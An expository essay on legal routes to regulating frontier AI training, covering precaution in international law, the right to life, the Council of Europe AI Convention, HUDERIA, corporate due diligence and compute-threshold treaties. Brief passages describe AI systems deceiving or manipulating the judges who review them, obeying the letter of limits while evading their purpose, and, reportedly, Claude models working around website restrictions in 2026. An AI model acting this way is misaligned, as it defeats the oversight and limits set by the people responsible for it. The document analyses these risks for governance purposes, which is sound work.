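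The seabed opinion is a fairly close parallel to frontier AI, because the state must act when a company does something risky, even if nobody has yet suffered harm. But a seabed contractor cannot start work without a state to sponsor it, whereas an AI company in most countries can start a training run without anyone's approval. Both opinions also interpret the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which expressly obliges states to protect the marine environment, and there is no comparable treaty on AI development.

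Druzin and colleagues also draw a duty to cooperate from the tribunal's 2001 order in the MOX Plant case, a dispute between Ireland and the United Kingdom over a British nuclear fuel plant. The tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required the two governments to exchange information about the plant's risks and devise ways of dealing with them. They consider cooperation essential for AI because no company or country wants to slow down alone. A duty to exchange information is a modest start, and the Convention already contains a similar one.

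### Tătar v. Romania

In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights cited the precautionary principle in support of its judgment against Romania. A father and son lived near a plant in Baia Mare that used sodium cyanide to extract gold. In January 2000 a dam there broke and released about 100,000 cubic metres of contaminated water. The Court was not satisfied that the pollution had worsened the son's asthma, but it still ruled against the state because the authorities had not seriously assessed the plant's risks or properly informed the people living nearby.

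A state can therefore violate human rights by failing to examine a danger, even if the applicant cannot prove that the danger made anyone ill. The same reasoning would support a duty on states to find out what frontier AI companies are training and what could go wrong.

However, the Court decided the case under the right to respect for private and family life, not the right to life. Cyanide is also a known poison, and the spill at Baia Mare had already happened, so the uncertainty was about how much harm it had done, whereas experts on frontier AI disagree about whether the gravest hazard exists at all. A 2017 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights is closer to the precedent Druzin and colleagues need, because it applied precaution to the right to life itself, though only for environmental damage.

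### General Comment 36

General comments do not bind states, but courts and governments take them seriously because they come from the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant. Much of General Comment 36 fits frontier AI well. Under the comment, a state must exercise due diligence against foreseeable threats from private companies, and it can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. It must continuously supervise some private bodies, such as hospitals and transport companies. It must also ensure that companies based on its territory respect the right to life of people abroad when their activities have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on that right, which is a wider duty than some governments accept. States should also have contingency plans, when necessary, for disasters that include massive cyberattacks.

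The Committee also limits states' duty to reasonable measures that do not impose "disproportionate burdens" on them. It mentions the precautionary approach only in paragraph 62, on the environment, where it merely asks states to pay "due regard" to that approach.

Druzin and colleagues generalise from that paragraph to any threat to life that is large and grave but uncertain, relying on the principle that rights should give practical and effective protection. Yuval Shany, the lead author of General Comment 36, made the same point when he compared ignoring the causes of a violation to closing the stable door after the horse has bolted. Druzin and colleagues add that the threat need not come from a person, since the European Court has applied the duty to natural disasters. A model that had escaped human control would not fall outside the duty just because nobody intended the harm.

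The main obstacle is *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, in which the European Court asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. A danger that a future model might pose to unidentified people would fail that test. Druzin and colleagues reply that courts apply a broader duty to dangerous activities, such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. They add that the Committee has considered a threat from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away, though it found no breach of the right to life. These examples show that a danger need not be imminent, but they give less support for a duty to act on uncertain dangers, because methane and floodwater are much better understood than frontier models.

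### Weapons, and the act of making them

The UN Human Rights Committee applies the right to life to the development of weapons as well as their use. Under paragraph 66 of its General Comment 36, states must refrain from "developing, producing, testing", acquiring and using weapons of mass destruction, and must take all necessary measures to stop them from spreading, including to non-state actors. In paragraph 65, the Committee takes the view that states should not develop and put into operation autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement until it has been established that their use would comply with the right to life.

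These paragraphs show that human rights law can deal with more than how people use a technology. The idea goes back at least to *CCPR General Comment No. 14* (1984), in which the UN Human Rights Committee discussed nuclear weapons. An analysis from LCNP, an American lawyers' group that works on nuclear policy, quotes the comment's reference to growing concern at their "development and proliferation".

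But paragraph 66 gets much of its force from other treaties. The UN Human Rights Committee tied the duties in it to states' existing "international obligations", and states had already banned biological and chemical weapons and agreed to limit the spread of nuclear ones. In the drafting debate, a speaker pointed out that states had widely ratified these treaties, but that no convention covered radiological weapons. The Committee could write firmly about weapons development largely because governments had already agreed on most of the rules, but they have agreed on no such rules for frontier AI.

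A frontier model is also not a weapon of mass destruction in the Committee's sense, since most people use it for tasks such as writing code. The duty to stop proliferation is more promising. If a model could substantially help a terrorist group make a pathogen, "all necessary measures" might include requiring the developer to test for that ability and protect the weights from theft. This would address only one danger from frontier AI, but a state could rely on the Committee's own words without extending a principle of environmental law.

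### A duty to act or a permission

Lawyers disagree about whether precaution requires a state to act or merely allows it to.

The weaker reading, that states may act, has solid support. WTO rulings allow a government to rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists, and the European Union's courts accept protective measures before it is fully clear how serious a risk is. A state that limited training runs could cite these rulings if a trading partner challenged the limit. But the rulings don't oblige a government to act if it prefers to do nothing.

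Druzin and colleagues therefore adopt the stronger reading, under which states must act. They cite Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, who thought precaution could amount to an obligation to act even when the evidence is inconclusive. Critics reply that such an obligation gives too little weight to the benefits of AI.

A more radical version of the strong reading shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must show that its activity is safe. The UN General Assembly's 1982 World Charter for Nature took this approach to activities whose harmful effects people do not fully understand. Under a 1992 treaty on the North-East Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that the dumping would not be hazardous. In a 1995 dissent, Judge Weeramantry of the International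 Court of Justice justified the shift on the practical ground that the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it. This is true of AI companies, which know far more about their unreleased models than any regulator does.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina objected to mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between the two countries, and argued that precaution required Uruguay to prove that the mills were harmless. The Court accepted that a precautionary approach might help it interpret their river treaty, but held that this did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues cite the ruling in a footnote and concede that a reversal lacks sufficient international support. International law does not already put the burden on AI developers, though a legislature could do so by statute, much as medicines law does with drug manufacturers.

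The paper's own version of the shift also takes effect late. It would deny a developer permission to put AI products on the market until the developer fully understands their potential harms, so it would not cover a company that trains a model and only uses it internally.

### Human rights as design limits

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022) instead want developers to build AI systems that respect negative rights, which protect people from interference, such as the right to life, the right to property and the right not to be tortured. They leave out positive rights, such as a right to health care, because not every AI system should have to fulfil them. They choose rights over "human values" in general because people disagree about values, but almost every country protects life and property to some extent, so governments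 might agree to make these protections binding.

Lists of rights are too abstract for an engineer to implement, so Bajgar and Horenovsky define behaviour as respecting human rights if a particular system of courts or commissions would judge that it does. Before acting, the AI uses what it has learned from case law, statutes and human feedback to estimate how likely those bodies would be to find that its plan violates a right, and how serious the violation would be. It rejects plans that are too risky, and if its estimate is too uncertain, it chooses a safer plan or asks a person.

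In a system that maximises a numerical reward, a penalty can enforce the limit. Let R be the most reward that the system could earn from its task, and p the highest acceptable chance of a violation. The penalty for a violation should then be:

penalty = R / p

If the task is worth at most 100 points and the acceptable chance is 1 in 10,000, the penalty is 1,000,000 points. A plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation then carries an expected penalty of 1,000 points, ten times the most it could earn, so the system does better by doing nothing. (Bajgar and Horenovsky describe p as the probability that the system respects the right, but the formula gives sensible results only if p is the chance that it does not.)

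They would support these technical limits with an international convention that lists the protected rights. National courts would enforce it against developers, and a specialised international agency could monitor risks and settle disputes. Private companies would then have to design their systems to respect human rights. The state's duty to protect life, by contrast, binds companies only through the laws the state chooses to pass.

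Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that the formula works only if the reward has an upper limit, since a system with unlimited reward could always find a plan worth the penalty. They also note that capping the reward would change how the system treats risk, and that a system might obey the letter of a limit while getting around its purpose.

An AI that needs a favourable judgment has an incentive to deceive or manipulate the judges. One possible remedy is to have the system predict the results of its plan, then use a random draw to decide whether it may go ahead. If the plan is blocked, later judges can assess it from the description without being influenced by its effects. The paper still regards this problem as one of the main open ones. It also warns that negotiations between governments could weaken the protected rights and that a country might ignore some of them. It excludes military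 uses from its scope.

Recognising violations is probably easier for a model than avoiding them. In a brief experiment reported in the paper, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly objected to a plan to push people towards conspiracy theories, although the paper does not present this ability as robust. Current models reason about such cases far better. But a model can recognise a limit and still ignore it, as Anthropic's Claude models did in 2026 when they worked around restrictions on real websites.

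The proposal also does little to help a government decide whether to allow a training run. The limits apply to what a system does, and no one can test whether a system has learned them until it has been trained. Someone who stole the weights might be able to train the limits away.

### What the duty would require in the example

Suppose the company in the running example is based in the United States, which has been a party to the Covenant since 1992. The right to life already binds the country, whereas the Convention does not. However, the United States has declared that the Covenant's rights are not directly enforceable in its courts, and it does not let individuals complain to the Committee. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is also customary law, which would bind China too, but it is much less clear that this custom includes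 a duty of precaution.

A state that did nothing would probably be in breach. Governments and developers have publicly warned of the danger, so the state would struggle to show due diligence if it had no law on frontier AI and no official who could ask a company what it was training. *Tătar* suggests that failing to assess the risk could itself be a violation. The duty does not depend on a death having occurred, so it would begin before a model's release, and it would cover a company's internal use of the model as well as its sale.

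Beyond that minimum, it is unclear what the state must do. It might require developers to publish a safety policy and report serious incidents. Druzin and colleagues would probably want more, since they quote a European Court standard for dangerous activities under which the state must regulate their "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision". For the company in the example, this could mean a licence before the training run, security rules for the weights, and official supervision of internal use. But the Court gives states considerable freedom to choose their methods, and the Committee does not ask them to accept disproportionate burdens. The government could argue that publication and reporting are a reasonable response to an uncertain danger, and a court might well agree.

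An official could not tell from the right to life whether licensing should start at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP, and so whether a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP needs a licence. The right also does not provide an inspectorate to examine training records or a procedure for halting a run within ten weeks. Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave the form of regulation to others. One state might therefore meet its duty by licensing the company's training run, and another by asking the company to publish a policy and report its accidents.

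## The view that existing human rights instruments can be extended

The right to life does not specify how strictly a state must control a training run. Some supporters of human rights law think governments could settle such questions by adding to existing instruments. They could attach stricter rules to the Convention or make companies' voluntary human rights duties legally binding.

Wade Hoxtell argues for the Council of Europe's AI Convention in *Anchoring Global AI Governance* (December 2025), a policy brief from the Berlin think tank GPPi. The negotiators avoided detailed rules because these would soon be out of date and might deter states from joining, so the Convention's effect depends heavily on what the parties add later. The Council has experience with this approach, and its treaties on data protection and cybercrime attracted members well beyond Europe. Hoxtell admits that the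 Convention leaves gaps on private companies and national security, but he considers those compromises politically necessary, and a new treaty would probably need similar ones.

In a 2026 Council of Europe leaflet, the organisation's Secretary General, Alain Berset, also says that AI laws must address "the evolutions of AI still to come".

### Interpretation, amendment and protocols

The easiest way to extend the Convention is through interpretation. Its Conference of the Parties could extend it to internal use by recommendation, but could hardly turn an exemption for research into a duty to license research that way.

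An amendment could remove the exemption altogether. Any party can propose one, as can the Conference or the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body. The Committee must then approve the amendment, and under Article 28 it takes effect only when every party has accepted it. A single government can therefore block a change, and this becomes more likely as more states join.

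A protocol avoids that veto because it is a separate treaty, attached to the Convention, that binds only the states that ratify it. The Convention has no article on protocols, but Article 23 provides for the parties to consider supplementing the treaty. GPPi's brief suggests that the Conference could in time be empowered to adopt protocols itself. For now it can only discuss them, and governments would have to negotiate and ratify the text. Those that ratified it could agree to license training runs above a compute threshold, despite the exemption in Article 3(3), because the Convention allows its parties to give wider protection than it requires.

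A state can also act alone, because Article 3 allows it to change its declaration on private companies at any time. Ukraine could switch from "other appropriate measures" to applying the main chapters in full, and Norway could switch the other way.

None of this would achieve much without a way to check that states comply. Hoxtell points out that the Convention has no clearly defined compliance mechanism, such as independent monitoring of governments. The Conference will have to design one. It must agree its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and those rules will determine how states report. Hoxtell wants it to publish the reports, give civil society a formal role and review how each country applies the treaty. The first parties will have the most influence over the mechanism, but strict reviews may deter states that have not yet joined.

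Even a strict review would examine a government's laws, not a company's data centre. A protocol on frontier AI would need its own inspectors or would have to require each state to appoint some.

### What the Council of Europe is working on

Neither the governments' committee in charge of the Convention nor the Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, appears to have publicly proposed a protocol on frontier or general-purpose AI. The Assembly has recently focused on how AI is used. In 2026 one of its committees held a hearing on "Safeguarding human rights in the AI-driven public sector", according to the Council of Europe's news page.

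Until the Conference of the Parties exists, a steering committee on new technologies, known as CDNET, looks after the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) give it eleven tasks to finish by the end of 2027. Seven concern HUDERIA, an impact assessment method, and none of the eleven is to draft a protocol. At its first meeting, in April 2026, the committee discussed which technologies to examine. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) lists quantum technologies, neurotechnology, AI companions and robotics among the areas of particular interest, but not the training of frontier models or the compute it uses.

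The committee could still take up the subject, since its mandate allows it to propose new standards. It is preparing a study of trends in the use of AI, due in June 2027, to be followed by a report on strategy. If negotiations on a protocol had to wait for that report, they would start in 2028 at the earliest.

The Council of Europe is also working directly with companies. In October 2026 it signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft (Daws, 2026, *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement*). Microsoft builds AI models and runs many of the data centres that other developers use, so the agreement could give the Council useful access, though it does not bind Microsoft's competitors.

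### A rights treaty that restricts research

The best precedent for a protocol comes from medicine. In April 1997 the Council of Europe opened a convention on human rights and biomedicine for signature in the Spanish city of Oviedo, and it came into force in December 1999. Article 15 of the Oviedo Convention lets scientists do research in biology and medicine freely, but subject to the treaty's other provisions and to laws that protect human beings. Some of those provisions are strict:

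- Article 13 allows a change to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of any descendants.
- Article 16 allows research on a person only if, among other conditions, the risks are not disproportionate to the potential benefits and a competent body has approved the project after an independent review.
- Article 18 bans the creation of human embryos for research.
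- Article 23 requires states to provide judicial protection that can prevent or stop a violation at short notice.

A 2005 protocol on biomedical research goes further by requiring reviewers to re-examine a project if something unexpected happens and consider whether the project has to stop. Researchers must still follow the protocol's basic principles when they take a project to a country that hasn't joined it.

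The organisation that exempted most AI research from one rights treaty had already regulated medical research in another. The medical research rules require approval before the work begins, a new review if circumstances change and a way to stop the work quickly, and they restrict moving it abroad. States have to enact these rules in national law, but can then apply them to private clinics as well as public hospitals. A licensing system for frontier AI would need most of the same features.

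### The ban on human cloning

The Council of Europe can also act quickly. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. A protocol to the Oviedo Convention opened for signature in January 1998, almost two years before the Convention came into force. Article 1 of the protocol bans any intervention "seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another", and Article 2 rules out exceptions.

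Governments acted on human cloning before anyone had cloned a person. The timing also suggests that they could draft a protocol on frontier AI now, without waiting for more states to ratify the AI Convention. But they moved unusually fast on cloning. They spent almost four years negotiating the second protocol to the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention before that protocol opened for signature in 2022.

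The negotiators finished the protocol quickly partly because they left the difficult question of how to define "human being" to each state. As a result, the ban may or may not cover cloned embryos used only for research. The Netherlands declared on signing that it took the term to mean someone who has been born. Negotiators on AI could postpone the definition of a frontier model in the same way, but companies would then train their models wherever the definition was narrowest.

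About thirty states have ratified the Oviedo Convention, including France, Spain, Switzerland and Turkey, and about two dozen have ratified the cloning protocol. Germany never signed either treaty because many Germans thought the Convention gave too little protection to people who cannot consent to research. The United Kingdom also signed neither, because it allowed scientists to create embryos for research, which Article 18 of the Convention forbids. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia took part in the drafting but did not sign.

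France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning at the United Nations in 2001, but governments could not agree on whether it should also cover cloning for research. In 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

### How far the comparison goes

The closest parallel to frontier AI is the rule on descendants in Article 13. It limits what scientists may do today in order to protect people who do not yet exist and so cannot be identified or give consent. The objection that a training run has no identifiable victim would therefore apply to this rule as well.

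AI training still differs considerably from medical research, which acts on a human body or an embryo. A training run adjusts numbers in a computer, and any harm comes later, often through somebody else's decision. The biomedical bans also depend on the researcher's aim, such as producing a clone, but an AI company does not intend its model to help a terrorist. A protocol on AI would therefore need a trigger that does not depend on intentions, such as the amount of compute.

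The politics may be the biggest difference. Reproductive cloning had few defenders and no industry, so states gave up little by banning it. Governments did not join the Oviedo Convention when it restricted research they valued, as Britain valued embryo research. Frontier AI is worth far more to the countries that lead in it than embryo research was to Britain, and the United States has not ratified even the much weaker AI Convention. Hoxtell thinks it very unlikely to do so under the Trump administration.

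A treaty ban also does little in countries that have not joined the treaty. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. They were born in China, which was not a party to the Oviedo Convention. A Chinese court sent him to prison under domestic law, but only after the children had been born.

### HUDERIA and a model without a defined use

A company could use HUDERIA now, whereas a protocol would take years. HUDERIA is a method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, drafted the original proposal. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) presents it as optional guidance that has no legal effect and is not meant to help interpret the Convention. The method has four elements, and a review that the company repeats for as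 long as the system exists.

The first element is a context analysis. The assessors describe the system's purpose, where people will use it, and whom it could affect. They then look for risk factors in its application, design and deployment, and make a first estimate of how severe and probable each harm is. In a final step, called triage, they decide how much further assessment the system needs and whether anyone should build it.

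The second element is consultation with people the system might affect. The third is a fuller assessment of how serious each possible harm would be, how many people it would affect and for how long, how reversible it would be, and how likely it is. The fourth is a plan that gives priority to avoiding harms, then to reducing them, then to restoring the victims' position, and last to compensation.

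HUDERIA suits a tool that screens job applicants, because the assessors know what the tool is for and who will apply. For the trillion-parameter model in the example, the first step is difficult because the assessors have to name the sector in which the model will operate, and it could operate in almost any. The "zero questions", which help them decide whether to build a system at all, begin with the problem it is meant to solve and whether existing technology would solve it better. The company could only answer that the model is meant to solve problems in general.

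Other parts of the method fit surprisingly well. One of the zero questions is about misuse beyond the intended purpose. The list of design risks includes theft and tampering, techniques that are hard to predict or verify (with large language models as an example), and weak testing. It also includes "capability escalation", a change in what a system can do that calls for a new assessment. To apply this during a training run, a company could test the model every week or two and repeat the assessment whenever a dangerous ability appeared.

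The company could also treat internal use as the model's purpose. Its plan for engineers to use the model to write code and help build the successor is specific enough to assess. HUDERIA could then prompt useful questions about whether anyone checks the code the model writes or could switch the model off. Consulting the people affected would be harder, since the gravest risks affect everybody.

Suppose the assessors conclude that the model has a small chance of helping someone cause a pandemic, but they have no reliable figure for that chance. The harm would be extremely serious, widespread and irreversible. HUDERIA doesn't prescribe how to weigh the severity of the harm together with its probability. It leaves the choice of method to the authorities or, where applicable, to the project team, which in this case works for the company that wants to train the model. HUDERIA therefore could not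 stop a reckless company from going ahead with a training run, though it could help an honest company make a better decision about one.

The Council of Europe mostly promotes the method for other purposes. According to its news page, it ran training sessions in autumn 2026 for health officials and for local authorities from 18 countries. Governments have also been cautious about endorsing the method. In February 2026 the Council of Europe announced that its ministers had approved the context analysis materials, but the formal decision records only that their deputies "took note of" them.

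### Due diligence by companies

The UN's Guiding Principles are not binding, but they apply everywhere, including in countries that have ratified no human rights treaties. Under them, a company should identify the harm it might do to people's rights, act on what it finds, track whether the action works and tell the public about it. Under Principle 24, a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible. A developer that followed this principle would put catastrophic risk near the top of its list, even at a low probability.

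The principles also cover suppliers. Under Principle 13, a company should avoid causing or contributing to harm, and should try to prevent harm to which its products are directly linked through a business relationship. A chipmaker that sells 50,000 processors to the company in the example should therefore ask what its customer will do with them, though no authority can penalise it for failing to ask. If the planned use could harm people, the chipmaker should use its influence over the customer to try to prevent that harm, and a supplier of scarce chips has a lot of influence.

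Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) combined these principles with advice on catastrophic risk in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*. They wrote it for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was preparing a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. They advise developers to begin human rights due diligence as early as possible and repeat it regularly. They also go through the Universal Declaration article by article, asking, for instance, how a system's decisions could affect the right to life.

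The guidance also lists warning signs of catastrophe: failures that hit several critical services at once, badly specified goals, and models with many possible uses beyond the intended one. The list includes systems that could improve AI algorithms by writing code. This describes the internal use in the example quite well, although GPT-3 and PaLM were the leading language models when the guidance was written.

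Barrett and colleagues regard human rights as an important part of preventing catastrophe, partly because disasters often hurt disadvantaged people most. But their guidance keeps the two subjects fairly separate. Its human rights questions are mainly about what a system decides or how people use it, while the warning signs are in the section on rating risks. The guidance shows that one assessment can cover both subjects, but it sets no limit on training. It was never likely to, because the team had decided not to recommend anything that would unreasonably limit innovation in beneficial AI.

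### Due diligence as European law

In 2024 the European Union made due diligence compulsory for large companies through its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. It then cut the law back before any company had to comply. Under amendments completed in February 2026, the directive covers European companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with that much turnover within the Union. The amendments also removed the Union-wide rules on liability to victims and postponed compliance until July 2029.

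AI developers therefore do nothing under the directive yet. France and Germany have older due diligence laws, but their legislators were mainly thinking of factories, mines and supply chains. The large technology companies' due diligence is voluntary and usually concerns a particular product. In 2019, for example, Google published an outside assessment of a tool that recognises celebrities' faces.

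The directive could still matter for frontier AI. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are large enough to fall under it, and OpenAI and Anthropic will too if they earn enough in Europe. The directive requires companies to look for possible human rights harm in their own operations, which would seem to include training runs, and its annex lists the right to life. Nobody has tested whether a supervisor would accept that a training run endangers life because of what the finished model might do.

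The directive covers less of what happens after a sale than the UN principles do. A company must examine its suppliers, but after a sale it is responsible only for distribution, transport and storage carried out on its behalf. An AI developer might therefore have to investigate the mine that produced the metal in its processors, while the chipmaker would not have to ask what the developer was using them to train.

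National supervisors will be able to order a company to end a violation, fine it, and take interim measures if there is an imminent risk of severe and irreparable harm. This is closer to a power to halt a training run than anything in the Convention. But the directive has no compute threshold, and the company makes the first assessment of its own risks, so a supervisor might not hear of a ten-week run until it was over.

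## The view that frontier development needs its own treaty

Supporters of a separate treaty want governments to regulate training runs and the chips that perform them, so that governments don't learn of a run too late. The mildest drafts would require audits that can lead to a pause, while the strictest would ban every large run and place inspectors inside data centres.

### Why regulate the run and the chips

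Harm to people's rights usually becomes visible only after it happens, and a model halfway through training may not have affected anyone yet. But the chips training it can already be observed, because they are housed in a large building that uses an enormous amount of electricity.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes an earlier study's description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Governments can find a large data centre, deny chips to a company that breaks the rules, and count the operations the chips perform. Governments could not do the same with algorithms, which a company can copy in minutes.

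The supply chain also makes control easier. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines those processors require. Inspectors could therefore track most new chips from a few factories, although China is building its own supply chain.

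Probably the best argument for using compute is that developers can work out how many operations a run will take before training starts, whereas nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities than operations, but they settle for compute for this reason. They want to stop dangerous models before training because, once such a model exists, governments must also control how people run it, which takes more invasive measures.

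However, the link between compute and ability is an observed pattern, not a law of nature. Scholefield and colleagues consider other measures but find problems with each. Parameter count rises with compute and is harder to monitor, training data quality has no standard measure, and abilities are hard to forecast. They conclude that compute thresholds are "a necessary if imperfect regulatory tool".

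### A treaty that can pause a run

Scholefield and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. In March 2025 they and Martin, an independent researcher, reviewed the proposals for international AI agreements made since 2023. They mention the Council of Europe's Convention among existing efforts that many researchers consider insufficient because so many rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

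The reviewed proposals set very different compute thresholds for regulation, mostly below those in enacted laws. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil chose 10^21 FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10^23, Robert Trager and others 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25. The example run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP is 12 times the highest of these thresholds and 120,000 times the lowest.

The proposals also differ on what should happen above the threshold. Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would reserve the largest permitted training runs for a multinational consortium. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others would base limits on risk rather than compute, and would ban development at an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate safeguards exist.

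Most of these researchers want a treaty, but not all want the same kind. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend a framework convention that lists its future protocols at the outset and sets dates for negotiating them, neither of which the Council of Europe's Convention does. Others think governments will not agree on any treaty soon and would rather build on existing organisations and voluntary standards.

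Scholefield and colleagues then propose a treaty of their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would cover civilian and military models. It has a compute threshold but no figure. The parties' AI Safety Institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and revise it. Above it, a developer would have to accept:

- tests of the model during development, at intervals the institutes approve, with access to its inner workings
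- an audit of its security, including protection of the weights
- an audit of its risk management and of how seriously its staff take safety, as inspectors do at nuclear plants

Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report how much compute they use. The treaty would make no exception for an international laboratory.

If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the state must ensure that its development pauses. But the paper also says that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose such a risk, which is a stricter standard. The two standards lead to different outcomes when tests are inconclusive, which could happen often. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

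The company in the example would almost certainly be above the threshold, wherever the institutes set it. If the institutes tested the model every two weeks, they would have about five chances to stop the training run. It is less clear whether the treaty would cover the months of internal use, because its conditions apply to development. The institutes could examine the successor once its own training began, but the paper does not specify whether they could suspend the existing model's work on the successor.

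An American company would also face mainly American testers. Institutes may get deep access only to models developed in their own country, so governments would have to trust one another's results. China has no official national institute, although researchers have identified five Chinese organisations that together do similar work.

### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 goes much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They do not expect developers to learn to control such a system before building it, and they want a halt that could last for decades.

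The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that safely, so the draft relies on a presumption: any unauthorised training that breaks the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. The limits are:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must hand over its code, data and compute estimate for review, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre.
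- Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no permission.
- Models that existed before the agreement may receive no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

A technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, and could pause an approved run if the model showed worrying abilities.

The training run in the example would use 120 times the maximum allowed. At the speed assumed earlier, the company's 50,000 chips would pass 10^22 FLOP in about eight minutes and 10^24 in about 14 hours, so it would break the ban on the first day. If the company had finished the model before the agreement began, it could keep using the model to write ordinary software, but it could not train a successor of similar size or use more than 0.1 per cent of the original training compute to train the existing model further.

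The agreement controls chips before anyone uses them. Within 120 days, each state must find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. Owners keep their chips but need approval to move them. The technical body also tracks new chips from the factory to the data centre, and sales to countries outside the agreement are refused by default.

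Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size is slow. Running efficiently, it would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone hiding one such cluster could train a harmless model quickly but would need far longer to train a banned one.

The draft also restricts research. States would have to prevent work that would greatly improve general-purpose AI, make it possible to spread training across many small sites, or produce more efficient AI chips. They could not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body prohibits. Each state would have an agency to advise researchers and penalise offenders, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. The precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret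 by default. These powers raise serious questions about privacy and academic freedom.

Enforcement begins with a request for an explanation, which the suspected state must answer within five days. It can escalate to sanctions, the surrender of chips and, as a last resort, "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. The draft allows these actions against states that have not joined, and justifies them as self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. This stretches the article considerably, since it refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one in any ordinary sense. A state that has not joined also would not have consented to strikes on its data centres in advance, as a party could.

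The draft makes only secondary use of rights law. Scher and colleagues suggest the 1951 Refugee Convention as a possible basis for giving whistleblowers asylum. In a footnote, they raise the idea of extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence at humanity's expense.

### How the limits would end

A government that is asked to give up frontier AI will want to know for how long. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper for a July 2026 workshop on AI governance, Finke (2026) examines when states should relax a limit on training compute and how they could leave the agreement. Such an agreement is meant to reduce the risks from advanced AI, but states may be concerned about different risks, such as rogue AI, engineered pandemics, military instability or unemployment. If they never agree on why they are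 limiting AI, they will struggle to agree on when to lift the limit.

Finke looked at existing agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that defined when its purpose had been achieved. They mainly set rules for leaving early. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause about "extraordinary events", and North Korea used a similar clause to leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, though many states do not recognise its withdrawal.

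Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limits by whether they track the real risk, preserve national sovereignty, are verifiable by states, and have a precedent, in that order of importance. A fixed end date is easy to verify but unrelated to the risk. An absence of AI accidents is weak evidence of safety, because the models that caused no accidents would be less capable than the ones developers wanted to build next. Someone could also stage an accident to keep the limits in place.

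Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness corresponds most closely to the risk, but is difficult to turn into a rule. In an example Finke gives, paid testers attacked a system for 3,000 hours in total, and none defeated it on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the test to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days. A government that had lifted the limits after the first test would have done so too early.

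Finke proposes postponing the decision. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The proposal follows the 1985 ozone convention in leaving the specifics for later, but unlike the convention, it would impose restrictions from the start.

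Extending the limits requires agreement, so on the most natural reading a state that wants them to lapse need only refuse. Finke suggests letting a smaller group of states approve the next phase if unanimity seems unlikely. Companies that expected the limits to lapse could also spend the five years preparing for a burst of training, which Finke acknowledges as a weakness of any fixed term.

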